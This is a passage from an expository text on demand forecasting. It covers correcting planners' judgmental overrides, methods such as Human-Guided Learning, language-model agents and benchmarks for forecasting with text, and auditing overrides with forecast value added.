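| Dates | 11 to 24 June |
| Confidence | 90% that the coupon appears. If it does, an 80% chance that the first week's effect is between 14 and 36 |
| Expiry | 24 June, or earlier if the supplier cancels or somebody adds the coupon to the promotion calendar |
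| Final forecast | 102 bottles in the first week, 87 in the second |

The planner enters the effect and the chance of the event separately, and the software multiplies them. With a chance of 0.9, an effect of 24 bottles becomes about 22, and an effect of 8 becomes about 7. If she entered only a total, nobody would know whether she had already allowed for the coupon not appearing. The 24 is the average from the three past coupons, which she uses so that she doesn't just copy the latest one.

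The expiry date matters because an override can stay in the system after the reason for it has ended. If this one stayed through July, it would add 22 bottles a week for a coupon that customers could no longer use. The override also has to end once the coupon is in the promotion calendar, because the model may then include the coupon's effect in its forecast.

Suppose the coupon appears and the store sells 98 bottles in the first week. The forecast value added is |80 − 98| − |102 − 98| = 14 bottles. The system can store the 18 bottles above the model forecast as a rough estimate of the coupon's effect, though some of the 18 may be due to chance. The next planner will then have four past coupons to compare instead of three.

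## Correcting overrides and combining them with the model

A company can use a planner's judgment without accepting her override exactly as entered. Its software can average her forecast with the model's, or shrink her change by an amount estimated from past overrides. It can also use only her information that an event is coming and estimate the effect itself.

### The equal average

The simplest method, which needs no records, is to average the model's and the manager's forecasts with equal weight, as Blattberg and Hoch (1990) recommended in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*. In the five business forecasting situations they studied, a combination of model and manager always did better than either alone. On average, its R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains) was 0.09, or 16%, higher than that of the better of the two.

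Combining the two forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel out. If both forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the error variance of the equal average is a quarter of the sum of the two variances. The average therefore beats both forecasts when the larger standard deviation is less than about 1.73 (√3) times the smaller. If the standard deviation is 15 units for the model's errors and 20 for the planner's, it is 12.5 for the average's. With 15 and 30, as in the earlier example, it is 16.8, and the company should keep the model's forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the larger standard deviation must be less than about 1.30 times the smaller for the average to beat both.

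Averaging the two forecasts equally suits a manager who makes hers without seeing the model's. A planner who overrides a forecast has already seen it, so averaging halves her change. Suppose she expects 140 units, sees the model's forecast of 100 and cautiously enters 120. The average of 120 and 100 is 110, which gives her original estimate of 140 a weight of only a quarter. *COLLABORATIVE HUMAN-MACHINE LEARNING SYSTEM* (2025), a patent application for a method of combining forecasts, cites evidence from Fildes that, for this reason, equal weights are not the best choice in practice.

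Like a planner who always settles halfway, averaging also discards half the effect of any event that the model doesn't know about.

### A correction learned from past overrides

A company with a log of overrides can replace the fixed half with a number it estimates:

corrected forecast = model forecast + c × override

With c = 0.5, an override that raises the forecast from 100 to 140 becomes 120. Setting c to 1 leaves overrides unchanged, and setting it to 0 ignores them. If planners' adjustments tend to be too small, c can be greater than 1.

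To estimate c, the company compares each past override with the change that would have made the forecast exactly right. The value that minimises the squared errors is

c = sum of (override × needed change) ÷ sum of (override²).

The table shows five invented increases. The sums are 2,500 and 5,000, so c is 0.5.

| Override | Needed change | Error as entered | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
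| +10 | +12 | −2 | −7 |
| +20 | +4 | +16 | +6 |
| +20 | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| +40 | +15 | +25 | +5 |
| +50 | +26 | +24 | −1 |
| Mean absolute error | | 13.4 | 5.8 |

The correction more than halves the average error, although it makes the third override, which was perfect, less accurate. The gain looks larger than it would be in future weeks because it is measured on the same five overrides used to estimate c. A fair test needs different overrides, so Fildes and colleagues split each of their four companies' data into an estimation set and a test set.

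Increases and decreases need separate values of c. Planners at the manufacturers described earlier raised forecasts about twice as far as needed, which suggests a c of about 0.5 for increases. Their decreases moved the median bias by 16.2 percentage points when 14.0 would have been enough, which suggests a c of about 0.86. These figures are rough because they come from medians, but a single c of 0.7 would have left the increases too large and made the decreases too small.

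An older method, from the econometrician Henri Theil, corrects the final forecast without using the model's. It fits a line through past outcomes and final forecasts, such as

corrected forecast = 20 + 0.8 × final forecast.

The correction changes a final forecast of 150 to 140, and one of 50 to 60. It removes a constant tendency to forecast too high or too low, and a tendency to make high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low. It works even if the company has overwritten the model forecasts, but it can't separate the planner's mistakes from the model's.

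In their 2025 reanalysis of real overrides, Fildes and colleagues found that a statistical debiasing procedure improved the performance of the adjusted forecasts. They made the corrections after the event, however, so planners had no opportunity to respond.

### Human-Guided Learning

A correction still relies on the size of the planner's change. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, proposed a method that ignores the size. They call it Human-Guided Learning, and it works like this:

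1. The planner flags a coming week as having a special event, such as a price cut.
2. The software stores the flag with the model forecast and, later, the outcome.
3. A regression on past weeks estimates a, b and d in the formula: forecast = a + b × model forecast + d × flag. The flag is 1 in a week with an event and 0 otherwise.
4. When the planner flags another week, the software adds d to the forecast.
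5. After each new outcome, the software estimates the formula again.

The planner's judgement therefore enters the training data as a yes or no. The researchers argue that people are good at noticing when something unusual is about to happen, but that an algorithm with records of similar events is better at estimating its effect.

They compared this with Integrative Judgment Learning, an existing method whose formula uses the size of the override instead of the flag. If a is 0 and b is 1, this is the correction described above.

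An invented example shows the difference. Before four past price cuts, the planner raised the forecast by 60, 20, 40 and 60 units, when the right changes were 30, 24, 36 and 30. With a = 0 and b = 1, her overrides give a c of 0.6, and her flags give a d of 30. For the next price cut, she raises a forecast of 100 by 70. Integrative Judgment Learning then forecasts 142, and Human-Guided Learning forecasts 130. Integrative Judgment Learning keeps some of her knowledge if she knows that this price cut is unusually deep, but Human-Guided Learning is safer if she is only feeling optimistic.

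### The laboratory results

The patent application reproduces the study with its equations and tables. In the main experiment, 353 people each forecast 30 periods of demand. Demand rose by 5 units per period with very little noise, and the model captured this trend perfectly. In some periods, a special event added 35 to 47 units. Participants received a warning before each event and saw how likely different sizes were, but the model had no information about these events.

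The table gives the mean absolute scaled error in ten later periods with events. This measure divides the forecast's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the training data.

| Method | What the person provides | What the software does | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary override | A forecast, after seeing the model's | Nothing | 0.38 |
| Correction for average past error | A forecast, without seeing the model's | Shifts it by the person's average past error | 0.56 |
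| Equal average | A forecast, without seeing the model's | Averages it with the model's | 0.43 |
| Effect added in full | The event's effect | Adds it to the model forecast | 0.49 |
| Integrative Judgment Learning | The event's effect | Weights it by regression | 0.31 |
| Human-Guided Learning | A flag | Estimates the effect by regression | 0.31 |

The best evidence for a learned correction comes from comparing the two groups that estimated the event's effect. Weighting the estimates by regression gave 37% less error than adding them in full. The poor result for the equal average is less informative, because the table covers only periods with events, when averaging halves the person's adjustment.

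Human-Guided Learning did as well as Integrative Judgment Learning even though the software received less information. But the events were all about the same size, so a flag was nearly as informative as a number. In a second experiment, with 95 people, the events added between 35 and 95 units and ordinary demand was much noisier. The scaled error was 0.89 for ordinary overrides, 0.60 for Human-Guided Learning and 0.47 for Integrative Judgment Learning. Integrative Judgment Learning probably did better this time because the participants' numbers now contained useful information about size.

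The second experiment may also have put the flag at a disadvantage. All participants made ordinary overrides, and the researchers calculated the results of the other two methods afterwards, treating any change as a flag. If people also adjusted forecasts in periods without events, those changes diluted the estimated effect.

### The results with professional planners

Brau and colleagues then applied both methods to the records of a large retailer from February to September 2020. The retailer had just introduced a machine-learning system that already used planned promotions, past promotions and stock levels. Planners reviewed the system's weekly forecasts for each product and store and chose one of ten main reasons for each override. The first ten weeks served as training data. The table covers the remaining weeks, which contain about 2.3 million forecasts for 73,121 combinations of product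 and store.

| Forecast | Scaled error | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning system alone | 1.02 | 60.1% |
| After planners' overrides | 1.04 | 60.8% |
| Integrative Judgment Learning | 0.96 | 58.6% |
| Human-Guided Learning | 0.96 | 58.2% |

When the company used the overrides directly, they made the forecasts slightly worse. Both learning methods made the forecasts about 6% more accurate than the system alone, so the overrides may still have contained useful information.

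Some of the gain probably does not come from the planners' overrides. The regression also estimates a and b, which can correct a model that runs too high or too low even in weeks without an override. Planners changed only about 9% of the forecasts in the dataset. If those forecasts were as accurate as the rest, the methods would have had to remove about two-thirds of the error in that 9% to produce the whole gain. The comparison did not include a regression on the model forecast alone, which would have shown how much the flags added, so a company trying the method should include one.

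Both learning methods beat the ordinary overrides for all ten reasons. Human-Guided Learning did better than Integrative Judgment Learning for the two most common reasons, discounted prices (190,935 overrides) and phantom inventory, or stock that exists only in the records (72,000 overrides). This fits the idea that the software needs many past cases to estimate an effect. But the p-values, 0.05 and 0.02, are weak evidence when ten reasons are compared. Nearly all the overrides were increases, so the study provides little evidence about correcting decreases.

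The patent application extends the method by adding the previous week's sales and override to the formula. In a regression on 1.3 million observations, sales tended to be higher in weeks with an override and lower in the week after one, possibly because customers stock up during a promotion and buy less afterwards. A planner's override for one week can therefore also improve the forecast for the next.

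### Combining a single number with a distribution

These methods produce a single number, but a company that stocks to a quantile needs a distribution. Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting*, sought to combine one person's number with a model's distribution. Staff at health centres in developing countries typically forecast a single number, while officials at the American aid agency USAID told the researchers that decision-makers care most about the upper end of the range, because of the risk of running out of contraceptives.

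The researchers tested two versions of their method on 1,360 monthly series from health sites in Côte d'Ivoire, with forecasts one to three months ahead. Both start by averaging the person's number with the mean of the model's distribution. The first version then reweights the model's quantiles, choosing weights that minimise the pinball loss as if that average were the outcome, while keeping the distribution's mean close to it. The second allows larger weights and rescales the distribution until its mean equals the combined number. (As printed, the first version's weights add up to 1 across all the quantiles. With 20 equally weighted quantiles, this would turn a median of 100 into 5, so anyone copying the method should check the researchers' published code.)

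The researchers had no access to planners' forecasts, so they used a demographic formula in place of expert forecasts. It estimated demand from the number of women living near each site, the share using contraception and similar figures. The last column of the table gives the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the accuracy of a whole forecast distribution. Lower values are better in both columns.

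| Forecast | Scaled error | Probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.743 | 9.997 |
| Hybrid, first version | 0.775 | 9.868 |
| Average of three machine-learning models, used in both hybrids | 0.847 | 10.286 |
| Hybrid, second version | 4.360 | 29.062 |
| Demographic formula | 16.072 | Not applicable |

The first version improved on the three-model average it started from, but did not differ significantly from the random forest on either measure. The second did badly, probably because it forced the distribution to follow a number that was sometimes far off. Its median scaled error was only 0.800, so its poor result came mostly from a minority of very bad forecasts.

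The demographic formula normally produces annual estimates for a whole country, and it contains none of the local knowledge that Hewage and colleagues hoped to capture, such as the withdrawal of a product. The experiment therefore shows how the two versions perform when given a poor estimate, but not whether a good planner's estimate would improve their results.

### When planners know about the correction

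A planner who learns that the software halves her changes can double them. If she wants to add 40 units for every promotion, when 20 would be right on average, she can enter 80 and still get 40.

| Stage | She enters | c | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not know about the correction | +40 | 0.5 | +20 |
| She doubles her changes | +80 | 0.5 | +40 |
| The company estimates c again | +80 | 0.25 | +20 |
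| She doubles them again | +160 | 0.25 | +40 |

The forecasts alternate between accurate and too high, and the log entries become unreliable. None of these studies observed this behaviour, and most could not have, because Fildes and colleagues corrected old forecasts and Brau and colleagues calculated their field results afterwards. In the laboratory, the regression updated its weights every period and the forecasts stayed accurate, but the participants were rewarded for accuracy and had no sales targets.

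Planners' overrides can change when the model changes. McKinley and colleagues found that retail staff made larger adjustments to forecasts from a new AI system, so a value of c learned under the old system could have been wrong for the new one.

Teaching planners about their bias creates a similar problem. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) proposes that software should correct biased overrides and also show planners the corrections so that they improve. Van Hove works for a software company, and the article does not report a trial of the idea. If the planner learns to enter +20 instead of +40 and the software still halves her change, the forecast rises by only 10. The planner's company would need to estimate c again from overrides made since the feedback began.

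A planner can't double a flag, but she can use it too often. If she flags ten events that each add 30 units and ten weeks in which nothing happens, the estimated effect falls to 15. The forecasts are then 15 units too low for the real events and 15 too high for the uneventful weeks. The planners Sroginis studied made a similar mistake in practice when they added too many events to their model.

### Rare events and exceptional overrides

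An estimate of c from a few overrides is unreliable. If overrides are typically about 20 units and the random error in sales has a standard deviation of 20 units, the standard error of c is about 1 ÷ √(number of overrides). With 25 overrides, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 100, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 0.7.

Few items have that many overrides. At the retailer, planners gave a firm-wide event as the reason for about 1% of the forecasts in that category, which is one case every two years for a product in one store. Pooling the stores gives 2,889 cases, but a single event can affect hundreds of stores, so there are far fewer separate events.

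A compromise is to combine an item's own estimate with the pooled one, giving the pooled estimate the weight of, say, 20 overrides. If an item has five overrides with a c of 0.9 and the pooled c is 0.5, the company would use

(5 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 25 = 0.58.

The item's own record counts for more as overrides accumulate.

Correction can also spoil an important override that was accurate. Suppose a planner makes nine routine increases of 20 units when 10 would be right, and one increase of 300 because a customer has confirmed an order for that amount. With c = 0.5, the company removes 90 units of error from the routine forecasts but adds 150 units of error to the exceptional one. If it includes the large order when it next estimates c, the estimate rises to 0.98 because squaring gives large overrides a lot of influence, and the routine increases then go through almost unchanged.

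Human-Guided Learning would not solve this. If past confirmed orders averaged 80 units, a flag would add 80 and leave the company 220 short. In the second laboratory experiment, the flag did worse than the number when events varied in size, which is a mild version of the same problem. Nobody in these studies reports losing a critical override, but one such loss would barely change the average error over thousands of forecasts. In the laboratory, the researchers also replaced the most extreme forecasts with less extreme values before the analysis, which could hide such a case.

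The company can exempt overrides backed by evidence from the correction, as it can with limits on override size, and leave them out when it estimates c for the rest. In the example, the company applies the 300 units in full and uses a c of 0.5 for the routine increases, so all ten forecasts are right.

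## Using language models to propose or check overrides

Much of the evidence for a good override is in writing, such as a customer's email confirming an order, a supplier's note about a coupon, or a street festival listed on the council's website. A numerical model can't use this evidence until somebody turns it into data, so being able to read it has been the planner's main advantage. A language model can also read it and suggest how much to change the forecast. The planner still has an advantage when she knows something nobody has written down, such as a supplier's remark on the phone, or when she can judge which messages to believe.

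A forecast support system could use a language model to propose an override, check a planner's override, or explain the forecast. Researchers have mostly tested the first use, with past data and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Planners did not use a language model at work in any of the studies.

### An agent that edits a forecast

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, by researchers at the travel company Trip.com, describes an agent (a language model that can run other software) that revises forecasts. It works like this:

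1. TimesFM, Google's pretrained model, forecasts each day. The software stores this model forecast next to past sales and an editable copy, which becomes the final forecast.
2. The agent looks up holidays, past sales in similar periods and notes on how its earlier revisions turned out.
3. For each event, it records the dates affected, the size of the change, the evidence and a confidence level. If the model forecast already reflects the event, it should propose nothing.
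4. It edits the final forecast using a few permitted actions. It can multiply, add to or cap the values over a range of dates, replace the values on chosen dates, or apply a list of such changes.
5. The software checks every action and logs those it accepts. It blocks changes to past sales, to the original model forecast and to dates outside the forecast period.
6. When actual sales arrive, the agent compares them with both forecasts and stores a lesson for next time.

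The confidence levels follow a fixed scale: 0.9 if two strong pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 for one strong piece, 0.5 for weak evidence, and 0.3 if the agent has only a user's instruction. A revision based on a planner's phone call with a supplier would therefore get only 0.3, though the call may be the one thing she knows that the agent cannot find out. The scale isn't based on how often past revisions were right, so 0.9 does not mean that a revision has a 90% chance of being right.

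The researchers tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route from January 2024 to May 2026. They compared it with unrevised TimesFM forecasts and with Prophet, a statistical model given the holiday dates. In a 23-day forecast around the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent's mean absolute error was 119, against 342 for Prophet and 530 for TimesFM. The company rescaled the sales figures, so these errors are not numbers of tickets. The table covers a 126-day forecast that included the same festival. The row for other days is calculated from the paper's figures.

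| Mean absolute error | Days | Agent | Prophet | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 3 | 28 | 241 | 304 |
| Spring Festival | 9 | 89 | 509 | 743 |
| Qingming Festival | 3 | 169 | 199 | 324 |
| Labour Day | 5 | 59 | 188 | 516 |
| All other days | 106 | 205 | 153 | 204 |
| Whole period | 126 | 186 | 183 | 260 |

The agent was the most accurate on every holiday. On other days it was about as accurate as TimesFM, whose forecasts it started from, and Prophet was better than both. Overall, the agent and Prophet had almost the same mean absolute error, but the agent's average percentage error was lower (18.9% against 27.3%). A better starting forecast might have improved accuracy as much as the agent did.

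For the Spring Festival, the agent found the matching dates in the 2025 lunar calendar and based its forecast on sales from those days. A rule written in a few lines of ordinary code could do the same, but the researchers did not test one. In the logged revisions, the agent also cites only the holiday calendar and past sales, not emails or promotion notes. The test is therefore weak evidence about the agent's ability to read text, which is the reason for using a language model.

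In a separate test, the stored lessons raised the error from 172 to 176 in one week and reduced it from 93 to 60 in the next. The lessons mainly recorded that sales had been running above the forecast, so the agent was reacting to its latest errors, much as planners do.

No planner took part in any of these tests. The researchers suggest that future versions ask users to approve revisions with a large effect. They name TimesFM and the agent software they used but not the language model, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

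### Forecasting with text

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark of forecasting with text. Each of its 71 tasks pairs a series of numbers with a manually written text containing information essential to the forecast. In one task, the researchers changed a cash machine's withdrawals to zero on certain days and wrote in the text that nobody would be able to reach the machine on those days. Language models did well, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had the best average score when the researchers simply asked it for a forecast.

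Real text is rarely this helpful. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 190 real series of search interest, commodity prices and exchange rates, using real news and calendars. The table shows the error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the previous season.

| Method | Relative error |
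|---|---|
| TimesFM, without text | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o, with text | 0.643 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with text | 0.650 |
| Gemini rewrites the TimesFM forecast | 0.653 |
| Gemini revises it by writing code | 0.713 |
| Gemini revises it with a fixed set of functions | 0.720 |
| Equal average of TimesFM and Gemini | 0.619 |

All three kinds of revision made the TimesFM forecast worse. The fixed set of functions, which most resembles the permitted actions in the Trip.com system, did worst. Restricting the actions makes revisions easier to audit but doesn't make them accurate. Averaging the two forecasts worked best, with 4% less error than TimesFM alone. An equal average of TimesFM and GPT-4o came second, with a relative error of 0.627.

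Gemini revised forecasts better when it was given a past example and an explicit option to leave the forecast unchanged. On a smaller set of forecasts, its error fell from 0.782 to 0.707, compared with 0.750 for TimesFM. *JudgeCast* (2026) illustrates how a language model adjusting electricity price forecasts can fail, including by making unnecessary changes or changes in the wrong direction. An auditor can therefore check a language model's proposals the same way as a planner's overrides.

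Most of the benefit of text came from dates and holidays. Gemini's relative error was 0.787 with only a description of each series, and adding dates and holidays reduced it to 0.670. Adding news as well did not help (0.674), but then adding information about related series reduced the error to 0.650. A numerical model can also use a calendar, so a company should try that before paying for a language model.

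*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models and reported that newer models make better use of text. The table shows the average error of hourly forecasts three days ahead, on a standardised scale.

| Model | Weather, numbers only | Weather, with text | Electricity, numbers only | Electricity, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.808 | 0.639 | 0.484 | 0.423 |
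| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.917 | 0.865 | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.077 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.772 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 0.699 | – | 0.491 | – |
| Chronos-2 | 0.693 | – | 0.474 | – |

Text helped all three language models, but only Claude Opus 5 beat both pretrained time-series models. Some of the gain for weather may come from published weather forecasts in the text, in which case the language model was partly copying another forecaster. For market prices, repeating the last price beat every method.

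### Finding the right message

These benchmarks supply the text, whereas an agent at a company would have to find the one useful email among thousands. Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, tested this kind of search with 279 tasks and about 10,000 artificial documents, many of them distractors, such as a report about the right subject but the wrong period. Forecasts improved substantially with the correct evidence. But most of the search agents found less than 5% of that evidence, more than 70% of their citations pointed to distractors, and the text they retrieved could make forecasts worse than having no text.

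A planner could attach the relevant email and leave the language model to estimate its effect. This resembles Human-Guided Learning, where the planner flags an event and software estimates the size of its effect. None of these studies tested this division of work, but it would avoid the step at which the agents failed most clearly.

### Information from after the forecast date

A test on past data can be misleading because the language model may have learned the outcomes in training. Liu and colleagues found that, when forecasting search interest, Gemini 2.0 Flash's error was about 15% higher after its training cutoff (the date its training data end), and DeepSeek-V3's was about 12% higher. The errors of two time-series models whose training data excluded the periods before and after the cutoff changed by less than 2%. In share price tests by Tan and colleagues, language models performed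 on average 147% better on data from before their cutoffs.

This problem may affect the strongest result in the table above. *Nexus* (2026), which tests forecasting agents on the same benchmark, left out Claude Opus 5 because the model's training data overlapped the test period. Tan and colleagues report using only periods after each model's training cutoff, which conflicts with *Nexus*. Comparing the same model with and without text doesn't rule out the problem, because a dated news report could help the model recall what happened next.

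A search can also return articles written after the forecast date. Specialists who checked 500 cases for Tan and colleagues found later information in 43 (8.6%). The number fell to 8 (1.6%) when two language models had to agree on each event's date and authenticity. Even a small leak matters, because if later information allowed perfect forecasts in 8.6% of cases and changed nothing else, the average error would fall by 8.6%, about twice the gain from averaging TimesFM and Gemini.

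A public model's training data is unlikely to include a company's own sales, but it may include news of a heatwave or a competitor's collapse. The company should therefore test on weeks after the model's training cutoff, using only messages that had arrived by the forecast date. Stored lessons need similar care. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) keeps outcomes and dates out of its lessons and applies them only to periods other than those they came from.

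### Invented evidence and shared sources

Language models may reason wrongly from real facts more often than they invent facts. After the automated checks, specialists judged 1.6% of the events in *LEAF* to be fabricated, but they agreed with only 17.3% of the reasons a language model gave for an event's effect on the series. Software can check that an email exists and contains the quoted sentence, but somebody still has to judge whether the sentence justifies adding 30 units to the forecast.

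A planner may also mistake a language model's agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose both read a sales manager's message predicting a record week and raise the forecast by 30 units. The message is still the only evidence. If the errors in each estimate have a standard deviation of 20 units, averaging the estimates reduces it to 14.1 when the errors are independent, but only to 19.5 when their correlation is 0.9. The system should record the original source of each claim and count that source once. Otherwise, the agent could assign its top confidence level to a claim because the same rumour was recorded twice.

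An experiment with human forecasters suggests how a shared assistant could affect a whole team. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people online to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights on the last day of 2023. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions based on the habits of very accurate forecasters. Another could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group could consult DaVinci-003, an older, weaker model that the researchers told not to give forecasts.

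| Standardised error | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both assistants reduced individual errors, by 24% and 28%. The biased one helped about as much even though its own forecasts were worse on all six questions. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers with an assistant helped people think. But one question, about Bitcoin's computing power, confused many participants and strongly affected the results. When that question was excluded, the good assistant did better than the biased one.

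The biased assistant improved individual forecasts but nearly doubled the error of the group's median (last row), which is a risk for teams. This probably happened because it pushed many people in the same direction. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and including the Bitcoin question reverses the result. Every group used a language model, so the experiment cannot show whether either assistant was better than none. The participants were not revising a model's forecast, and GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023.

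### Questioning an override

A language model could ask a planner for evidence when her override looks unusual. The closest test had models check forecasts rather than overrides. In *The Forecast Critic*, a study done at Amazon, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed language models charts of past values with a forecast and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. The researchers had deliberately added errors to half of the forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.88 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, while a human expert scored 0.97. Newer Claude models did no better. All the models had most trouble noticing that a forecast lacked the usual rise for a promotion, which is one of the errors a planner most needs to catch.

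False alarms would make up a larger share of a checker's questions in practice, where fewer forecasts are bad. Suppose a checker questions 88% of bad overrides and 12% of good ones. If half of 1,000 overrides are bad, 88% of its questions are justified. If only 50 are bad, it questions 44 bad overrides and 114 good ones. Only 28% of its questions are then justified, and a planner would soon learn to ignore them.

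A language model may check overrides better by asking for supporting documents than by judging a chart. In the auditing experiments of *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents kept the audit team's expected figure when management's explanation had no support, and revised it when documents backed the explanation. A checker that required documents would filter out overrides based on vague optimism, but also those based on a supplier's spoken remark. It should therefore let a planner record a phone call as evidence and proceed.

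A language model used to check overrides may also make the same mistakes as the planner. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested language models on decisions about how much to stock and found that they reacted to the latest demand more than people did. After large errors, the models' rate of adjustment towards the latest demand approached 100%, while people's rarely exceeded 40%. GPT-4o justified its changes with plausible phrases about finding a balance. A model checking overrides could therefore approve a planner's overreaction to last week's sales and give her a well-written reason for it.

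### Explaining a forecast in words

A language model can turn a table of effects into a sentence, but it can add a cause the forecasting model never used. Suppose the table shows a level of 90, a promotion effect of +40 and a price effect of −10. The language model might write, "Sales should reach 120 because warm weather will strengthen the promotion," although the forecasting model has no weather data. A planner who expects a heatwave would then leave the forecast unchanged, believing it already includes the extra sales.

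Fluent wording makes such a mistake harder to notice, and earlier experiments found that explanations can make people accept wrong advice as well as right advice. The software can reduce the risk by taking every number and cause from the stored breakdown, using the language model only for the wording, and rejecting any sentence that attributes part of the forecast to an input the forecasting model did not use. For the forecast of 120, the planner would read, "The promotion adds 40 units and the higher price removes 10. The forecast does not use weather data."

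## Measuring whether people and model do better together

A planner's override, a statistical correction and a language model's revision all change the model's forecast, so a company can test them the same way. To see whether a change made the forecasts more accurate, it compares the error before and after and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Finding out whether the change also earned the company more money usually takes a trial.

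### Comparing every version of the forecast

Gilliland's *FVA A Reality Check* compares forecast value added with a regulator's test of a new drug, because it examines what each step of the process contributes and not only the final error. The procedure is short:

1. Before the test begins, choose the items, the weeks, the error measure and the rules for leaving data out.
2. Store every version of each forecast, with the time and the person or software that produced it.
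3. Make a naive forecast from the sales known when the model ran. If the model forecasts three weeks ahead, the naive forecast can't use last week's sales.
4. Calculate the error of the naive, model and final forecasts on the same items and weeks.
5. Subtract each version's mean absolute error from that of the version before it, and give a range for the difference.

The table applies this to four invented drinks. One of them is the iced tea in the week of the festival.

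| | Model forecast | Final forecast | Outcome | Model error | Final error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | 100 | 110 | 105 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Iced tea | 80 | 95 | 100 | −20 | −5 | +15 |
| Cola | 120 | 125 | 110 | +10 | +15 | −5 |
| Tonic water | 60 | 60 | 62 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | | | 9.25 | 6.75 | +2.5 |

Suppose the store sold 90, 85, 130 and 64 bottles the week before. A naive forecast that repeats those sales has a mean absolute error of 13 bottles, so the model reduces the error by 3.75 and the overrides reduce it by another 2.5.

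The whole gain comes from the iced tea. The planner moved the lemonade forecast from 5 bottles too low to 5 too high, made the cola forecast worse and didn't change the tonic water forecast. Across these three drinks, the mean absolute error rose from 5.67 to 7.33. The four values in the last column have a standard deviation of 8.7, so their average has a standard error of 4.3. With so few items, the 95% interval for the average runs from about −11 to +16 bottles, so the auditor can't tell whether the planner's overrides generally help.

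More items narrow the interval, but less than their number suggests because, as with coverage, one heatwave affects many forecasts at once. If each week has m items, and the forecast value added of any two items in the same week has a correlation of r, then

effective number of observations = total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With 500 items over 20 weeks and a correlation of only 0.05 between items in the same week, the 10,000 forecasts carry about as much information as 385 independent ones. If the forecast value added has a standard deviation of 20 units, the standard error of the average is 1.0, rather than the 0.2 obtained by treating the forecasts as independent. An easy way to avoid this mistake is to average over the items in each week and treat the 20 weekly averages as the observations.

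An auditor who divides the results into groups should group them by something known before the outcome, such as the direction of the override. Grouping them by outcome is misleading, because in weeks when sales turned out unusually high, even a good forecast was usually too low, and almost any upward override looks like an improvement.

### When overrides reduce the variance of the errors

A planner can have useful information and still make forecasts worse, because her overrides also contain errors of their own. The web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* derives how useful the information has to be. The final forecast's error is the model's error plus the override, so

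variance of final errors = variance of model errors + variance of overrides + 2 × covariance of the two.

The covariance is the average product of the two quantities after subtracting each one's own mean. It is negative when the planner tends to raise the forecasts that are too low and lower the ones that are too high. The overrides reduce the variance of the errors only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

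covariance < −½ × variance of overrides.

Random overrides have a covariance of about zero, so they add their full variance to the errors. If every override were the same multiple of the change needed, the condition would hold for any multiple between 0 and 2, the same range that applies to a single override.

The table applies the condition to the four drinks and to the merchants' overrides in the car-parts trial that Kesavan and colleagues ran.

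| | Four drinks | Car parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of overrides | 31.25 | 2,361.16 |
| Covariance with the model's error | −43.13 | −2,064.82 |
| Covariance needed | Below −15.63 | Below −1,180.58 |
| Net change in error variance | −55.00 | −1,768.48 |
| Average override | +7.5 | +0.32 |

The merchants met the condition comfortably, and their overrides were about the right size. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the overrides and ignoring the minus sign gives 0.87, the share of each override that the company should have kept to minimise the error variance. This is the correction factor c from earlier, estimated after removing the averages. Applying it would have reduced the error variance by 1,806 instead of 1,768, a gain too small to be worth the trouble. However, items sold in many stores have the largest errors, so they dominate a variance pooled over the whole range. When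 the researchers compared groups of items, they first divided each forecast by the number of stores under review.

A forecast's mean squared error is the variance of its errors plus the square of its bias, so overrides can also help by correcting bias. If a model forecasts 10 units too low on every item and the planner adds 10 to each, the mean squared error falls by 100. She needs no knowledge of any particular item to do this, and software could make the same correction. The merchants' average override was only +0.32, so almost none of their improvement can have come from shifting all the forecasts by the same amount. For the four drinks, bias correction accounts for 12% of the fall in mean squared error.

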